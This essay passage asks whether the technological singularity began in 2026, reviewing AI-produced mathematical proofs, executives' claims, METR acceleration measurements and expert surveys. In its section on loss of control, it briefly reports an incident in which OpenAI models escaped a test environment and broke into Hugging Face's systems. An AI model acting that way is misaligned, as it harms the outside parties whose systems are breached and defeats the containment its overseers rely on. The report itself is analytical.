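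Suppose treatments add 0.2 years of life expectancy per calendar year at first, and this figure rises by 0.02 each year, reaching one year per calendar year in year 40. Somebody with 30 years left at the start still has 14 left in year 40, and their remaining life expectancy grows from then on. Somebody with 15 years left at the start dies in year 30. A modest difference in age or health therefore separates people who die within decades from people who might live for centuries.

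This example involves no runaway growth, because medicine improves by the same amount each year and has no feedback loop. De Grey expects the required pace of improvement to fall after the Methuselarity, because the remaining kinds of damage take longer to do harm. Medical progress could then slow down without anyone's remaining life expectancy falling. Insurers' and pension funds' models would fail, because they assume that the risk of death climbs steeply with age. So far this is only a forecast, and life expectancy has never risen by a year per year for long.

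### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the strongest candidate, because the changes have already begun. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have their AI models solve ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). In May, OpenAI shared a model's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that each solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one.

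On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

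On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from the same unreleased model. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

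Many of these manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results had such proofs. Human readers have to check the rest, and they soon found mistakes. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error in one had also undermined the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

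Some manuscripts were also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee says a senior colleague looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

A computer check of a proof's code doesn't show that the accompanying paper is right, because the two may contain different arguments. Anders Hansen and colleagues at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the written paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

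OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October. One was a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about turning a needle in as little space as possible. Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, rests on sound foundations. Five physicists took charge of that 1,147-page proof and later released its Lean code with an assessment. Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak kind of existence, which the official statement of the Millennium problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, the proof could pass every computer check and still not show what OpenAI says it does.

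### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how prime numbers are distributed. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,627 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that such errors never grow much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count. Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859 as a conjecture about the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. He conjectured that all these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2.

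In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a question about primes related to the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American reported at the time that the hypothesis itself was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". OpenAI's October manuscripts included a much weaker claim than the hypothesis, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. If true, this would limit the error in estimating the number of primes up to 10²⁴ to roughly 10²¹, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly 10¹².

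On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis and a generalised version of it. Mathematicians had long ago proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Alpöge steered the work towards adapting one of those proofs, by Sergei Stepanov. The main device in Stepanov's proof has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, but Claude suggested how to construct a counterpart, using techniques that Alpöge says he has not mastered. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A timeline Claude drew up for him begins on 6 October, less than seven weeks before the announcement.

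Alpöge published no conventional paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the groups that maintain the language and its main library of mathematics certified the proof a day later. They had checked four things:

1. Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis in the library.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
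3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third check matters because a valid proof of the wrong statement would pass the other three. The fourth guards against a flaw in any one checker.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that the proof, including the generalised version, also passed his own tests. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. This shorter version also passed, after a five-hour final check.

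Human understanding is much less advanced. Rubinstein is writing a readable account with the help of AI, and his 265-page draft still rests on 13 unproved hypotheses. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that nobody fully understands the proof yet. As of early December, no journal had published a complete account, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award the prize. The institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*.

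There is very strong evidence that the theorem is true, but no one can yet explain why from beginning to end. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand.

### Has mathematics run away?

Mathematics has several feedback loops. Results suggest further results, and Alpöge says that an argument in OpenAI's earlier work helped him see that the Riemann hypothesis could be settled. Later proofs can also use any theorem in a Lean library. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model generates its own problems, because a few of the problems it solved were so specialised that they doubted anyone at the company would have posed them. If they are right, the supply of problems no longer depends on people. Infobae reports that OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about whether the model does this.

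But most of the acceleration came from outside mathematics. Mathematicians could do more in October than in February mainly because AI companies had used money, chips and the software loop to build better general models. If those models stopped improving, the loops inside mathematics might be too weak to keep progress accelerating.

The count of results went from one in May to ten in August and 372 in October, but this is poor evidence of runaway growth because a company decides when to publish and how many results to include. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, and the company says there are thousands. To measure growth, we would need to test successive models on the same set of hard problems and include the failures.

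There is better evidence that old models have failed. Until recently, some forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unproved until 2035, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. In October Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, suggested that people and AI together might prove it by 2050. A proof the next month was consistent with his suggestion, but hardly anyone reading it would have expected one so soon. Established ways of judging mathematics are also under strain. Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, said the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". Journals assume that a proof's author can explain it and that a few referees can read it.

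Other models have held up well. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and confirmed what most number theorists already believed. If the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is correct, it will contradict more of what experts believed.

It is also unclear whether the year's results required superhuman minds. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Yates calls November the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably their most difficult mental work. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University instead compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. On the day of their announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician, released an incomplete proof that he had worked on for almost twelve years without AI. Conrad, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, thought it credible and without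 major gaps, according to the news report in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. If Masullo's approach works, a person could have solved the problem at about the same time. AI's advantage would then be speed, perhaps weeks instead of years, which Vinge called weak superhumanity.

### Driving and housework

Physical work has not changed nearly as much. When Elon Musk called the Riemann proof the singularity, the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. Other users answered that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and that self-driving cars with superhuman abilities already carry paying passengers (NDTV, 2026).

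Both sides can be right, because a self-driving car can be safer than a human driver in the cities where it operates and useless on an unmapped mountain road. Mathematics probably differs from driving in large part because its results are easier to check. A computer can test a proof quickly, as often as its designers like, and identify exactly which step fails. A robot learning to load a dishwasher must deal with real plates or an imperfect simulation of them, and it can't make a million attempts in an afternoon. If this explains the gap, we should expect AI to transform programming and other easily tested work before nursing or plumbing.

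### Does everything have to change at once?

Some futurists think an upheaval in one field shouldn't be called a singularity. In Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, David Wood complains that Singularity University, which teaches courses on fast-improving technologies, uses "singularity" for disruptions such as digital photography's replacement of film. He regards these as singularities with a small "s" and contrasts them with Kurzweil's usage, which he summarises as a simultaneous disruption of all aspects of human life. Wood's own definition has four parts: an unprecedented break in history, AIs comprehensively more intelligent than people, a change that takes a decade at most, and outcomes practically impossible to foresee.

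Mathematics in 2026 clearly fails the second part. Wood also has a good practical reason to be strict, because people who hear that the singularity has reached mathematics may wrongly conclude that it is about to reach everything else.

The reply is that progress may be too uneven for AI to transform every field at once. The former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner said in October that some models were already superhuman in specific fields while still struggling with tasks that people find easy. Suppose AI transforms mathematics in 2026, medicine in 2032 and physical work in 2045. By 2045, people's lives would have changed as much as Wood expects, but over 19 years, so by his definition no singularity would have occurred. Someone tracking each field separately would have seen all three changes as they happened.

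This reply is most useful to people who want to observe change or prepare for it. A university, for example, has to decide now how to train mathematicians, whatever happens in robotics. The reply explains causes less well, because the same general models could drive all three changes. The upheaval in mathematics would then be the first visible effect of a wider process, and the fields would be a convenient way to record how far it had spread.

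Wood's complaint about photography also shows why a field-specific use needs strict conditions. Digital cameras destroyed the business model of film companies, but they improved because chips did, and better photographs did little to produce better cameras. If the failure of an old model were enough, almost any successful invention would bring a singularity. The three questions set a higher standard:

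| Use | Feedback loop? | Runaway? | Do old models fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal certainty (Alarie) | Weak, possibly reversed | No | Yes, if it happens |
| Mass unemployability (Chace) | Not needed | Not needed | Yes, if it happens |
| Accelerating growth (Nordhaus) | Yes | Yes, if computing replaces labour easily | Yes, if it happens |
| Methuselarity (de Grey) | Not needed | No | Yes, if it happens |
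| Mathematics in 2026 | Yes, but largely driven from outside | Possible, but not measured | Partly, already |

Only Nordhaus's version meets all three conditions as a concept, and his tests found no sign that it was near. The economy is also a poor example of a single field, since it includes all the others. Mathematics is the only case with evidence that old models have begun to fail, and it could meet the other two conditions if progress continued to accelerate without help from better general AI models. The rest are thresholds or end points, and Alarie, Chace and de Grey could describe them just as clearly without the word "singularity".

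## Has the singularity begun, as some said in 2026?

In November, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis led Elon Musk to declare that superintelligence had arrived. Others had already announced the singularity, but they meant different things by it.

### The claims and the denials

Sam Altman made an early announcement in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he also forecast that AI would produce new scientific insights by 2026 and that robots would do physical tasks by 2027.

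On 25 July 2026, the podcast *Relentless* released a 70-minute interview with Altman about how to start a company. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, places his remark about the singularity about 17 minutes in. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage* quotes him as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Altman recalled that ten years earlier he and his colleagues had discussed the idea over lunch "in a very not-serious way". He also said that AI had been advancing along an exponential curve, and that no single moment stood out as the tipping point.

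Musk's position changed faster. Dnes.bg's *Мъск* reported that in 2025 he said AI was already more intelligent than most people but would need about five more years to surpass all of humanity. Srugim's *מאסק ואלטמן* reports that, a few days after Altman's podcast, he posted that AI was already superhuman in many fields and that humanity was in the singularity. (The Week puts his announcement a few weeks before the podcast.) According to El Cronista, he went further on 22 November, writing, "Undeniable superintelligence has arrived. Welcome to the singularity." He named no model and offered no evidence in the post, but the day before he had called the Riemann proof a feat of superintelligence.

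In his reply about driving and robots, Yann LeCun also mentioned that Musk, whose company Tesla makes cars, had billions of hours of training data. "And let's not talk about cats," he added. "That's a rather strange kind of superintelligence" (NDTV). On the same day as Musk's post, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI that could improve itself without limit. Ziua News' *Elon Musk ne-a urat pe X* (2026) contrasts Musk's view that humanity had crossed the threshold with Wang's description of one that it was approaching.

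Others in the industry denied that the singularity had begun. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of it "made up", although, according to Srugim, he had said earlier in the year that human-level AI already existed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined the word. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and concluded that none applied yet. He considered Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description.

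People who share a definition of the singularity may still disagree about whether it has begun. Van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, reports that two South African experts accepted the same test for a singularity but reached opposite conclusions.

### Which meaning each speaker used

Altman had predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence in most fields by 2030, so he can't have meant that superintelligence already existed. If he was right both about that and about the singularity having begun, his singularity started up to four years before the machines that Vinge thought essential to it. Vesti.bg concludes that he was using the word in its broadest sense, for a period in which progress compounds. Kurzweil used it similarly, and said in 2005 that people were already in the early stages.

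Altman's phrase "past the event horizon" suggests two other meanings. One is a limit on foresight, but he then made forecasts for 2026 and 2027, so he evidently thought he could still predict what was coming. The other is a point of no return, which is hard to test. As Bostrom said of a black hole, everything seems the same to someone who has just crossed the horizon, so a critic can't refute Altman by saying that daily life feels normal. Marcus answered that people could still switch the machines off if they wanted to.

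Musk and LeCun both took the singularity to require superintelligence, but LeCun denied that superintelligence existed. Musk had applied a stricter standard in 2025, when he said that AI was not yet more intelligent than everyone at everything. Sixteen months later, he accepted one extraordinary proof as enough. Either AI had improved much faster than he expected, or he no longer required it to be better than everyone at everything.

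Many news reports add another meaning. Mint describes the singularity as the point where AI overtakes people and starts to improve too fast for them to predict or control. People who used this meaning pointed to a July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that Altman gave his interview only days after this came to light.

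The incident is weak evidence that people have lost control of AI in general. Marcus points out that a person at OpenAI had started the test and that the company had not used its ordinary safeguards. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft blamed incompetence in isolating the system. The incident doesn't show self-improvement either. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, researchers at the University of Sydney, observed that a model is exactly the same after breaking into a system because it learns nothing from doing so. However, weak safeguards don't explain how the models were able to find and exploit weaknesses that their testers had not expected.

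Altman also had a commercial reason to make his claim, since OpenAI sells the systems he was praising and was preparing to go public. This raises the burden of proof, as Vesti.bg puts it, but doesn't make him wrong. Commercial interest doesn't reliably predict what an executive will say, though. Nvidia also profits from excitement about AI, but Huang dismissed the idea.

### The definitions applied

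The table applies each meaning to the evidence available in early December 2026.

| Meaning | What would meet it | Latest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Exponential progress or faster | Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 | Yes, but it began long before 2026 |
| Superintelligence | A system far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task | Extraordinary results in mathematics, large gaps elsewhere | No |
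| Intelligence explosion | Progress that keeps speeding up even if staff and computing power stay fixed | AI speeds up research, mainly as an assistant | Not shown |
| Loss of control | People can no longer stop or direct AI | Models escaped from a test with weakened safeguards | No |
| Prediction horizon | Present knowledge no longer supports forecasts | Experts moved their dates by years, mostly in one direction | Not shown |
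| Merger with machines | Brain implants that make people much more intelligent | No implant does this | No, and Kurzweil expects it by 2045 |
| New growth mode | World output doubles in weeks, or in a few years at most | The doubling up to 2019 took about 19 years | No |
| Infinite growth | Some quantity becomes infinite | Von Foerster's date passed on 13 November | No |

Infinite growth needs the least discussion. Von Foerster's date fell nine days before Musk's post, and the population was still finite.

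### Has progress sped up?

METR measures AI by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model can complete about half the time. When METR (2026) revised its estimates in January, it described a steady exponential rise. Moore's law describes the same kind of growth, so if exponential growth counts as accelerating change, the singularity began decades ago.

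A stricter reading requires the rate of progress itself to rise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves, including a straight line and a hyperbola, to past results on four measures of AI ability, then tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

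A single invention can raise the rate of progress once without making it rise again. If an index gained 5 points a year before reasoning models and 10 a year afterwards, progress did accelerate, but it may now be following a new straight line. METR's November report suggests a later speed-up at Anthropic, from October 2025 onwards. Before that report, Todd had offered other possible explanations for Anthropic's gains, such as catching up with rivals or using an unusually large amount of computing power to train one model. METR has since ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but catching up could still explain some of the difference.

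People outside Anthropic could hardly have noticed the change. As Mowshowitz points out, the company's public models alone were consistent with one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and an otherwise steady pace. The faster trend becomes clear only when the data include unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration.

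These measures may overstate or understate AI's real-world effects. METR's warning about easily checked tasks still applies, but METR also noted that scores had sometimes risen more slowly than those effects, according to a German version of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The measures also don't cover technology as a whole. The best-supported claim is that AI progress has probably accelerated at one leading company, which is much less than most people mean by the singularity.

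### Is any system superintelligent?

The Riemann proof may show superhuman ability in one area, though a mathematician guided the work. It is little evidence of the breadth that superintelligence also requires, because a system could prove ten other famous theorems and still be unable to run a small business.

Marcus tested breadth with a list of ten things that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do, from his bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. By his count, current AI could do no more than two. He counted before the autumn's results in mathematics, and he is a critic judging his own list, but one or two more successes would still leave most of the list undone.

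LeCun's driving example is weaker than it looks, because Musk could reply that driving takes quick perception and vehicle control, so it isn't an intellectual task and superintelligence doesn't require it. That reply wouldn't answer Bostrom. He said that current AI can't keep learning from experience, and compared using it to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". Accountants and lawyers learn a client's habits over months, and that is clearly intellectual work.

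Riemer and Peter go further and reject the idea that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale of intelligence. They write that AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. If they are right, there may never be a day on which AI overtakes humanity. People could still list tasks and agree on how many AI must be better at to qualify as "nearly every", but the date would depend on the list and the number they chose.

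Even many people who expect superintelligence soon placed it in the future. In October 2026, Alex Turner told the NDTV World Summit that it could be a year to 18 months away, which would be late 2027 or early 2028.

### Has AI research run away?

AI is already speeding up AI research, but still nobody has shown that the acceleration would continue without more researchers and chips. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' November report as evidence that Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. That threshold is for taking precautions, and a company can cross it even if its feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself.

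In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He published this before METR's report and said he could be wrong, since forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. METR's results make his estimate look somewhat pessimistic, but they don't refute it, because research can double in speed without a self-sustaining loop.

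Google's leaders have started to describe the loop as already under way. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). Brin was describing researchers and models working together on the next models, which METR also found at Anthropic.

Vesti.bg lists stronger signs to look for. AI would take over most of the research cycle while the human share kept shrinking, its gains would carry over to other fields, and each generation would help build a much stronger successor in less time than the last. Anthropic's record partly supports the third sign. METR's interviews are so far evidence against the first, although METR saw hints that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

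Even a real intelligence explosion might have no clear starting date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to begin at a fixed time, such as "8:52am on a Tuesday". He still thinks it useful to speak of a point by which it has clearly begun, when people are less and less involved in the process and each advance brings the next one sooner.

### Have forecasts failed?

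METR's report surprised several AI forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, had given about a 4 per cent chance to an acceleration like the one that happened. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, had expected a *superhuman AI researcher*, a system that can take over AI research, in about 2030. After reading the report, he moved his median estimate to 2027.

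Such misses don't prove that the future has become unpredictable. Someone who makes 25 independent forecasts and gives the surprising outcome a 4 per cent chance each time should expect about one such surprise. In these misses, progress was also consistently faster than expected, and people can correct a consistent error. If a forecaster's dates are always three years too late, subtracting three years makes them useful again. At a real prediction horizon, errors would be large in both directions, and no such correction would help.

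Some predictions have instead overestimated AI progress. Marcus notes that Musk promised human-level AI by 2025, which Marcus thinks proved false. But one entrepreneur's promise is weak evidence of what careful forecasters could have known.

Mowshowitz makes another argument against a prediction horizon, though he doesn't use the term. He thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already said how fast their work was going. If so, present knowledge could have supported a better forecast, and the forecasters were late because they gave too little weight to evidence they already had.

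The best evidence for a horizon is how little people now agree about the next two years. Mowshowitz advises readers to make plans that would work whether or not superintelligence arrived in 2027. Lifland fears that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. People who can't say whether 2028 will be an ordinary year can't see as far ahead as they are used to. Yet they can describe both possibilities and argue about the odds, which is the ordinary kind of uncertainty that Hanson defended in 1998. If Vinge was right, the harder limit on prediction would come only after superhuman minds exist.

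### Has the economy changed?

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defined the singularity as a period of economic growth so rapid that "the intuitions of standard economics begin to crumble". Even the slowest of Hanson's forecasts, a doubling every four years, requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. That is about five times the average between 2000 and 2019, and no such boom has followed.

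Employment also hasn't changed as one would expect in a new growth mode. Marcus cites a Wall Street Journal report that some large employers were hiring again because AI had proved expensive or limited, and that others wanted to bring back people they had laid off.

But a new growth mode could begin long before it noticeably raised world economic growth. Suppose an AI sector makes up a thousandth of the world economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3 per cent a year. Total growth is 3.1 per cent in the first year, 5.6 per cent in the sixth and 19 per cent in the ninth. Present figures therefore rule out a new growth mode that already dominates the world economy, but not one that has just started in a small part of it.

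### The same facts, different answers

Two people can accept all the evidence in the table and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Someone who follows Kurzweil and thinks of the singularity as a long period of ever faster change would say it has, while someone who follows Vinge would still be waiting for superhuman intelligence. No experiment could settle their disagreement, because both would expect the same result from any experiment.

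Even if Musk and LeCun agreed that the singularity requires superintelligence, they would still have to decide whether a superintelligence must be able to drive and how many failures to allow. To apply the definition the same way, they could agree on a list of tasks and a pass mark before looking at the results.

Other disagreements are about what will happen next. Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade, and he doubts that people will ever remember a single moment as the singularity. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts conflict regardless of what people call the outcome. Lifland's median forecast of 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher conflicts less directly with Marcus's forecast, because a machine could take over AI research and still lack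 many other abilities.

The economist Noah Smith, introducing Naam's essay on his blog, doubted that the dispute over an explosion matters much in practice, because he expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about 2040, but the dispute matters much more to people who have to prepare. Thirteen years of steady improvement would give them time to adjust, unlike an explosion in 2027.

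Vinge's forecast is also still open, because his window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. The newsletter Telling the Future treats it as having just run out, on the grounds that thirty years have passed since his 1993 essay. Vinge will have been right if the AI Futures Project is correct about 2027, but he was probably too early if Marcus is correct.

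## What does the word lead people to expect, and is it worth keeping?

Vinge's predicted window ends in 2030. The name may influence what people do until then, because someone who expects a single event will prepare differently from someone who expects decades of change or a series of separate upheavals.

### Deadlines, adjustment and resignation

People who expect a single event usually want a date for it, and then count down to it. Kurzweil's 2045 is the best-known date, but by November 2026 some people were measuring the time left in months. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote "Superintelligence is arriving" and said that what people did over the next year would greatly affect the world they ended up in. The computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Congresswoman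 Yassamin Ansari said "it can't wait until 2027" and called for a ban on superintelligence. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting such a ban in September, with 20-year prison sentences for anyone working on the technology.

These are plans for a threshold, where everything depends on what people do before they reach it. But the speakers were talking about superintelligence and didn't use the word "singularity", so their plans show what belief in a single arrival encourages, which may differ from what the word encourages. They may also have been responding to evidence, since Common Dreams read Wang's post as a reaction to the Riemann proof. A clear ban needs a clear threshold. If AI surpasses people in mathematics ten years before it can run a small business, lawmakers who ban superintelligence have to specify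 which of these abilities is illegal.

People who expect a sudden transformation can also be puzzled when daily life goes on as before. In July, Noah Smith wrote on his blog, Noahpinion, that superintelligence, "or whatever you want to call it", was certainly here, but the world was much the same. He observed that in science fiction, an artificial superintelligence quickly makes itself godlike in an explosive "singularity" that transforms the physical universe, and that many people concerned with AI safety had expected something similar. Someone who expected AI to spread as gradually as electricity did would have been less surprised.

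A long, smooth transition gives people a reason to adapt as they go, and Altman's "gentle" singularity suggests they can. This picture may also encourage delay, because no particular year stands out as the time to act, though that effect is harder to document.

A prediction horizon can make planning seem pointless, but not everyone who uses "singularity" in this sense gives up on planning. When James Pethokoukis asked what would come after the AI singularity, Instapundit's *JAMES PETHOKOUKIS* replied that, technically, nobody can know what is on the other side, and that if you can know, it isn't a singularity. This settles the question by definition, which is much what Hanson and Broderick complained about in 1998. Telling the Future also explains the singularity as the point where old models fail, but still says that the world beyond it "depends on the choices we make about AI now". People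 can have good reason to prepare for what they can't predict, just as a driver who can't see the road ahead in thick fog has good reason to slow down.

People who expect several transitions can watch a separate indicator for each. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) examines how far AI companies have handed the execution of research over to AI, on a scale from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Anthropic estimates that more than 90 per cent of its work is at level 3, "AI collaborates", or above. In OpenAI's research organisation, AI agents put in 5.7 workdays for every workday of human labour. A regulator could respond to these figures, for example by requiring more checks on AI-written code, without deciding whether the singularity has begun.

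Even people who expect a single explosion can prepare for several consequences. *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane* summarises Forethought's report *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which argues that making AI systems do what people want is only part of the preparation. The report also considers new weapons, dictatorships that rely on AI, and the moral status of digital minds. Each may need different laws and institutions, even if they all have the same cause.

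### Does the wording change what people believe?

The examples above show that certain expectations and plans go together, but not that the word "singularity" causes either. An experiment could test this by giving two groups the same forecast, with the word in only one version, and comparing what they expect and how they plan. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

Surveys show that other changes of wording can shift forecasts by decades. AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and published its latest round in September 2026 from answers it collected in December 2024. The researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the survey asked instead about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

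These dates should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks. A student choosing a career would have had 18 years under one wording and 74 under the other. The researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the large gap is unclear, though the definitions and the way they asked the questions may explain part of it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 69-year gap in the previous round, between 2047 and 2116.

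Only 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted for the latest round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. This could make both dates wrong, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between them, because both come from the same pool of researchers.

AI Impacts has also asked researchers about the intelligence explosion without relying on the term's reputation. One version of its question presents the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. Of the 299 researchers who judged this argument in 2023, 9 per cent rated it "quite likely" to be broadly correct, meaning a chance above 80 per cent. Another 20 per cent put the chance between 60 and 80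 per cent, and the other 71 per cent put it at 60 per cent or less.

This wording specifies what AI has to do, what speeds up, by how much and how soon, so we can compare it with events. In 2026 people still did an important part of the research at Anthropic, so AI had not met the condition, and the speed-up that METR measured there neither confirms nor refutes the argument. But technological progress is as hard to measure here as in Kurzweil's law, so people could disagree about whether it had become ten times as fast. Answers to the question also don't give a date, because someone could accept the argument and still believe that AI will never do nearly all research.

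In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts separately when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, how soon superintelligence would follow, and whether the result would be good or bad. The median answer to the first question was an even chance by 2040 to 2050 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. An expert could expect human-level machines early and superintelligence only decades later, which a single date for "the singularity" would conceal.

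In a more recent survey, from October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, human-level AI and superintelligence, and defined each term. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2 per cent (about 27 people) thought recursive self-improvement already existed, 22.3 per cent (about 23) thought human-level AI did, and 5.9 per cent (about 6) thought superintelligence did. So at least 21 believed that AI was already improving itself but was not yet superintelligent. If Cybernews had asked only whether the singularity had begun, some of these 21 might have answered yes and others no without disagreeing about what AI could already do. The sample is too small to represent the whole field, but this problem with asking a single question doesn't depend on the sample being representative.

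Researchers can also ask forecasters what they would conclude from evidence that doesn't exist yet. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records, how much AI progress would accelerate in several hypothetical situations. This distinguishes people who expect different evidence from people who would interpret the same evidence differently.

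### Is the explosion the wrong thing to argue about?

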